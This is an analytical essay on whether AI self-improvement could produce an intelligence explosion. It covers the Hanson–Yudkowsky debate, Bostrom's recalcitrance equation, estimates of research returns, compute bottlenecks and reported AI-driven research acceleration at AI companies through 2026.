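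The closest real case Hanson knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and its tools never seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. He applied similar reasoning to intelligence in 2014, in a passage that Brundage quotes. Because intelligence consists of many good mental modules, Hanson wrote, "there's no one place to improve it", and he saw no plausible way for one project to outpace the rest of the world.

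In the debate, Yudkowsky attributed the difference partly to how quickly a project's output becomes an input to its further work. Engelbart's tools helped his programmers but didn't change their brains, whereas an AI that improved its own design would change the designer. This difference is real, but a single AI would still need thousands of small insights, and it would have to find them itself or run enough copies to replace the community.

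Hanson also used past growth as a guide, because people who forecast from the details of a plan tend to be overconfident. In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes, he counted about four earlier transitions to faster growth, brought by animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He used these to predict that the next transition would take a few years at most and would leave the economy doubling every week to month. Even doubling every month, an economy would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Hanson expected this growth to spread across an economy of human minds copied onto computers, whereas Yudkowsky expected a single AI to pull ahead.

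Yudkowsky replied that essentially the same kind of brain produced all known technology, so past growth trends may not hold once engineers can redesign the brain. He compared this to the economist Robert Lucas's criticism of forecasts that assumed a stable tradeoff between inflation and unemployment, even though the tradeoff shifted when policy changed. As an extreme case, he imagined minds running a million times as fast as people. In about 21 hours, they would experience as much time as passed between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing, so it would be strange to expect them still to take 18 months to develop each generation of computer chips.

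Hanson objected that it is far too easy to invent new abstractions about the distant future, and that people should first test them on familiar cases. Hanson and Yudkowsky each seem to be right about the other's weakness. Four transitions are weak evidence for Hanson's prediction of a doubling time of a week to a month, and Yudkowsky conceded that his own model made only vague, qualitative predictions. Yudkowsky's reply gives good reason to expect faster growth than the old trend, but no way to calculate how much faster.

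Whether one project can pull ahead also depends on how easily improvements spread. Hominids pulled ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements did not pass to chimpanzees, but China can grow quickly by importing other countries' technology. Yudkowsky expected AI projects to share little and, above all, expected returns so large that a lead of a few days could become decisive. Hanson's arguments and the rapid progress of open-source chess programs persuaded him that a scenario in which projects share improvements was "not completely unthinkable".

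### Bostrom's equation

In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom put the question into a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort put into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. It includes work by the project's staff, useful work from the rest of the world, and the system's contribution to its own improvement. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Progress can speed up even as improvements become harder to find, if the effort grows faster than the difficulty.

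Bostrom called the transition from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence the "takeoff". A fast takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks; a slow one lasts many years or decades; and a moderate one falls in between. He considered a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one.

Bostrom expected optimization power to rise as people put more money and researchers into a promising system and the system did a growing share of the work. At what he called the crossover, the system contributes more to its own improvement than its makers and the rest of the world combined. From then on, each gain in its ability adds substantially to the effort behind the next. Grace (2014) did not think the argument held, writing in *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. By Brundage's account, she found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a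 technology strongly speeds up its progress.

Bostrom also thought recalcitrance might fall near the human level, because a machine could suddenly use resources that already existed. In a hardware overhang, there is already enough computing power to run vast numbers of copies of human-level software at great speed when it arrives. He estimated that a program that ran on a personal computer could get thousands of times more computing power for about a million dollars, though scaling up one that already needed a supercomputer would cost far more. In a content overhang, a machine that has just learned to read well can absorb the knowledge on the Internet.

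A reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* reasonably asked why a machine would reach human level without already having read most of the Internet. In the 2020s, developers used very large computing clusters to train language models on much of the Internet while the models were still well below human ability in general. The content overhang has therefore mostly gone. Some hardware overhang may remain, because the computers that train a model can then run many copies of it. But an overhang gives a single jump, so a sustained explosion has to come from growing optimization power.

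Bostrom conceded that the shape of the recalcitrance curve was not well known, and that a slow takeoff "cannot be excluded". He thought takeoff might be slow if the first human-level machine came from a large project that already used expensive supercomputers. The leading AI developers of the 2020s run projects of this kind.

### How growth depends on recalcitrance

Suppose that after the crossover the system supplies all the optimization power, and that this power equals its intelligence, *I*, which starts at 1. If recalcitrance is constant at 1, intelligence grows at the rate *I*, which gives exponential growth. If recalcitrance equals *I*, added difficulty cancels added ability and growth is linear. If recalcitrance is 1/*I*, intelligence grows at the rate *I*² and becomes infinite at time 1.

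| Recalcitrance | *I* at time *t* | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.9 | *t* = 0.99 | *t* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *I* | 1 + *t* | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.99 | 11 |
| 1 | e^*t* | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 | 22,026 |
| 1/*I* | 1/(1 − *t*) | 2 | 10 | 100 | infinite since *t* = 1 |

In every row, a machine improves itself and each improvement adds to the effort behind the next, but only the bottom two rows give what people would call an explosion. Even in the linear case, intelligence grows without limit. It would level off in this model only if recalcitrance became infinite at some finite level of ability.

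In the last row, every doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in the speed explosion. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time for one round of improvement shrinks rapidly toward zero. If developers needed at least a week to build and test each new system, growth could no longer follow the curve once it required shorter rounds. Ord also describes a case between the bottom two rows, in which intelligence grows at a rate proportional to *I* log *I*. It eventually overtakes every exponential but remains finite at every date.

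### What the equation leaves unmeasured

Bostrom gave no unit for intelligence, so the choice of scale matters here, as it does for Chalmers's proportionality thesis. On a logarithmic scale, the growth in the exponential row becomes linear, and the same machine's recalcitrance seems to rise instead of staying constant.

Even with an agreed scale for intelligence, measuring its growth gives only the ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance. This matters in one of Bostrom's examples, where he supposed that roughly constant effort doubles a system's capability every 18 months, which he thought was roughly in line with past progress in hardware and software. If constant effort produces exponential growth, recalcitrance must be falling as 1/*I*. Bostrom then let recalcitrance keep falling this way after the crossover, while the system added its own growing effort. The next doubling then takes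 7.5 months, and capability becomes infinite 18 months after the crossover.

But Yudkowsky notes that Intel put exponentially more money and researcher-hours into successive generations of chips, so the effort behind that progress was not constant. If effort had grown as fast as capability, the same history would imply constant recalcitrance and exponential growth after the crossover. If effort had grown faster, recalcitrance would have been rising, and growth would be slower than exponential. Yudkowsky adds that computing power grew faster than Intel's investment, which favors the runaway case for chips. For AI itself, the outcome depends on how many times capability doubles when research effort doubles, and neither he nor Bostrom had measured that number.

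## Diminishing returns and bottlenecks: the evidence so far

Critics of the intelligence explosion expect that number to be too low, at least in the long run. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He attacks only the assumption that they would then improve at an accelerating rate, and gives five reasons for doubt:

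1. A claim this extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence.
2. Good ideas become harder to find.
3. A single bottleneck can slow the whole process.
4. Growth runs into physical limits, such as energy supplies and the size of atoms.
5. Exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings and weather prediction.

Thorstad's strongest reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion are that ideas get harder to find and that the slowest step limits overall progress. His other arguments are weaker. Physical limits constrain hardware more than they constrain better software on existing computers. His point about linear gains depends on the choice of scale, as with Elo ratings. His demand for extraordinary evidence sets a standard of proof but provides no evidence about growth.

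### Harder ideas and a growing workforce

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, each billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Thorstad thinks Chalmers's example of Turing doesn't reflect this problem because it comes from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available.

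In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) measured the decline in research productivity across several industries. They divided the growth rate of each industry's output by its effective number of researchers, which they estimated by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the research effort needed grew 18-fold, so research productivity fell by half roughly every ten years.

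Thorstad uses this figure against Bostrom, whose example of runaway progress assumed roughly constant effort. Thorstad also argues that machines would face the same decline, because it comes from the problem rather than the researchers. He seems to be right on both points, but neither shows that progress would slow down if machines did the research. Over those 43 years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. If chips had been able to do chip research in proportion to their transistor counts, the research workforce would have grown much faster than the effort required.

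In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) apply the arithmetic of the speed explosion to the number of researchers instead of their speed. Each time AI becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many automated researchers, so progress speeds up as long as each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much research as the last.

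### The returns parameter

The returns parameter, *r*, is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* derives it from a standard growth model by the economist Charles Jones. In this model, the level of software, *A*, grows at a percentage rate proportional to *E*^*a* / *A*^*b*, where *E* is research effort. The exponent *a* is the return to research effort, which is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *b* is how fast ideas get harder to find.

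Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, effort is proportional to *A*, so the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*a* − *b*). Growth speeds up if *a* is greater than *b*, or equivalently if *r* = *a*/*b* is greater than 1. This threshold corresponds to *k* = 1 in Yudkowsky's reactor.

Suppose that *b* is 0.5 and the first doubling takes a year. If *a* is 0.6, *r* is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the one before. The doubling times add up to about 15 years, at which point *A* becomes infinite. If *a* is 0.4, *r* is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7 percent longer than the one before, so growth slows but never stops. The table shows how many doublings have occurred in each case.

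| *r* | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 14 |
| 1.2 | 5.9 | 16 | 40 |

The three cases look fairly similar for the first five years, so an observer during that time might struggle to tell which one was under way.

The value of *r* determines whether growth speeds up, but not how quickly. If *a* were 1 and *b* were 0.83, *r* would still be 1.2, but the doubling times would add up to about nine years. The total also depends on how long the first doubling takes. Eth and Davidson speculate that it might take only a month once AI fully automates AI research, which would shorten 15 years to 15 months. With a start that fast, even an *r* of 0.7 would produce roughly a 30-fold improvement in the first year. They also point out that *r* must eventually fall, since there is some limit to what software can do on a fixed set of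 computers.

### Estimates of *r*

Before AI does the research, *r* can be estimated by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of human effort. The best data in *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) are for the chess program Stockfish. Its developers measure how many Elo points each change adds, and these can be converted into equivalent extra computing time. The paper uses the number of tests the developers ran as its measure of research effort. It estimates *r* at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which is slightly below the threshold, but the true value could plausibly be above it.

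For four other fields they had only an average rate of progress and a count of the people publishing papers. Their central estimates were 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. None is significantly above 1. Epoch AI reports that Bloom's method gives about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole.

Stockfish has the best data, but chess programming may not be much like AI research. Language models are more relevant. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated *r* for language models at 1.89, but they considered the evidence highly uncertain because of weak data and doubtful modelling, and they recommended experiments.

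Most estimates for AI concern the computing power needed to train a system, but the number of automated researchers a company can run depends on the computing power needed to operate one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) therefore relies mainly on how quickly the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a science test has fallen. Combined with three estimates from training, this measure suggests that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the research staff of leading companies grows about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates on a logarithmic scale gives an *r* of 1.07.

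| Source | Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software overall | none given | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

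Eth and Davidson's range is a best guess, whereas the other ranges are statistical intervals. Eth and Davidson reached theirs by raising the efficiency estimates to allow for improvements made after training and for new abilities, both of which those estimates partly miss. They thought each might double *r*, but had little data on either.

Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. The estimates make an explosion plausible, and they count against Thorstad's view that it deserves very low credence. But they mostly come from a period when researchers' computing power was also growing quickly every year, and *r* might be lower without that growth.

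### The slowest step

Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks starts from a fact about algorithms. If a tenth of a program's running time can't be cut, the program can become at most ten times faster, however much the rest is sped up. AI research might face a similar limit if people still had to do a tenth of the work.

The maximum speedup rises as the share of work left to people shrinks. If people had to do only a hundredth of the work, the maximum would be a hundredfold. Tadepalli builds this into a model in which an explosion requires fast enough growth in both the efficiency of AI on tasks it can do and the share of research tasks it can do. Better efficiency alone leaves people as the bottleneck, while automating more tasks without better efficiency spreads the same computers across more work.

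Tadepalli estimates the share from the length of software and research tasks that AI succeeds at half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Under Tadepalli's assumptions about how research time divides between short and long tasks, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that previously only people could do. The resulting returns for automation are 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, but the interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

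Both conditions hold in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the inputs are so uncertain. Efficiency is the weaker condition in 80 percent of the simulations, so diminishing returns seem more likely to stop an explosion than tasks that resist automation. This conclusion depends heavily on task length being a good guide to what AI can do. A short task that needs unusual judgment could remain a bottleneck for years.

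### Compute bottlenecks

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power researchers need to run experiments and train new systems. If more or better researchers can't make up for a shortage of computing power, there is a compute bottleneck.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labor can replace compute. They measured this by the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to staff when wages rise 1 percent relative to the price of compute. If the elasticity is above 1, a growing number of AI researchers can keep speeding up progress on fixed hardware, provided that *r* is above 1. If it is below 1, fixed compute limits research effort, and an explosion would require ideas to get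 easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

They estimated the elasticity in two ways and got 2.58 and −0.10. The higher figure comes from counting raw compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee, which suggests that compute and staff are good substitutes. The lower figure comes from counting experiments close in size to a company's largest model. These models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though compute became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that staff could not replace them. The model does not allow an elasticity below zero, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

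The data can't settle which approach is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. They acknowledge that the lower estimate could be badly wrong if that number did change.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms let experiments use less compute, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But better algorithms also make the largest models more powerful, so experiments that have to grow with those models may need as much compute as before. Whitfill and Wu also show that a fixed ability to extrapolate from small experiments doesn't remove the bottleneck. If researchers can always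 learn from models a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments, but this gain comes only once. To escape the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to learn from experiments that kept shrinking relative to the largest models.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on whether compute is a bottleneck mixed. They calculate that with *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottlenecks, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. But they note that training runs can take three months or more. Improving models after training would shorten the wait, though nobody knows how far such improvements can go.

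In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that algorithms have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones, by about 2.5 times a year compared with 1.5. If many improvements help only at larger scales, progress on fixed hardware could stall even with an unlimited supply of good researchers. But researchers may have found such algorithms because they expected compute to grow, and might have found different ones without that growth.

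### Measurements inside AI companies

AI now does a large part of the work in AI companies. Chan and colleagues report that, at Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. These figures don't measure how much AI speeds up research.

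Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the feedback is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or compute. They assumed an *r* of 1, so each doubling of software efficiency has to double research effort. A doubling raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, by about 4.5 points, so each point has to raise research effort by about 15 percent. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive, which works out at only about 9 percent per point since early 2025.

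On these figures, acceleration was not yet self-sustaining, though Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is increasing. The result is sensitive to *r*, and Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models lowers the threshold to about 8 percent, slightly below the reported gain. But the reported gain is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think so, and METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that an Anthropic staff survey in an earlier risk report provided little evidence, partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

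In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which draws on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders can't properly check the estimate. The estimate is still better evidence than a staff survey because it concerns the models' actual rate of improvement.

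Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the acceleration is observed or expected. In an amended securities filing on November 10, the company said it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

If METR is right, the feedback loop Good described is operating, but a doubled pace doesn't show that *r* is above 1. Suppose AI tools double the pace of progress once and then get no more useful, while staff and compute stay constant. With *b* at 0.5, the pace falls by 29 percent each time software efficiency doubles, so after two doublings it is back to what it was before the tools. Companies can hide this decline by adding staff and compute. OpenAI, for example, said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding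 tools had grown 100-fold in six months. To show that the process sustains itself, researchers would need evidence that the pace keeps rising without such additions.

A doubled pace doesn't show that *r* is below 1 either. While people still do much of the work, doubling software efficiency less than doubles research effort, so progress might not sustain itself yet even if *r* is well above 1. It could become self-sustaining as AI takes over the remaining tasks.

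Forecasters disagree about how soon that will happen. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. That progress is good evidence about reasoning ability but weaker evidence about compute bottlenecks, because testing a mathematical idea doesn't require training a large model.

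Ege Erdil, who worked on the chess estimate, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published later that month, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.
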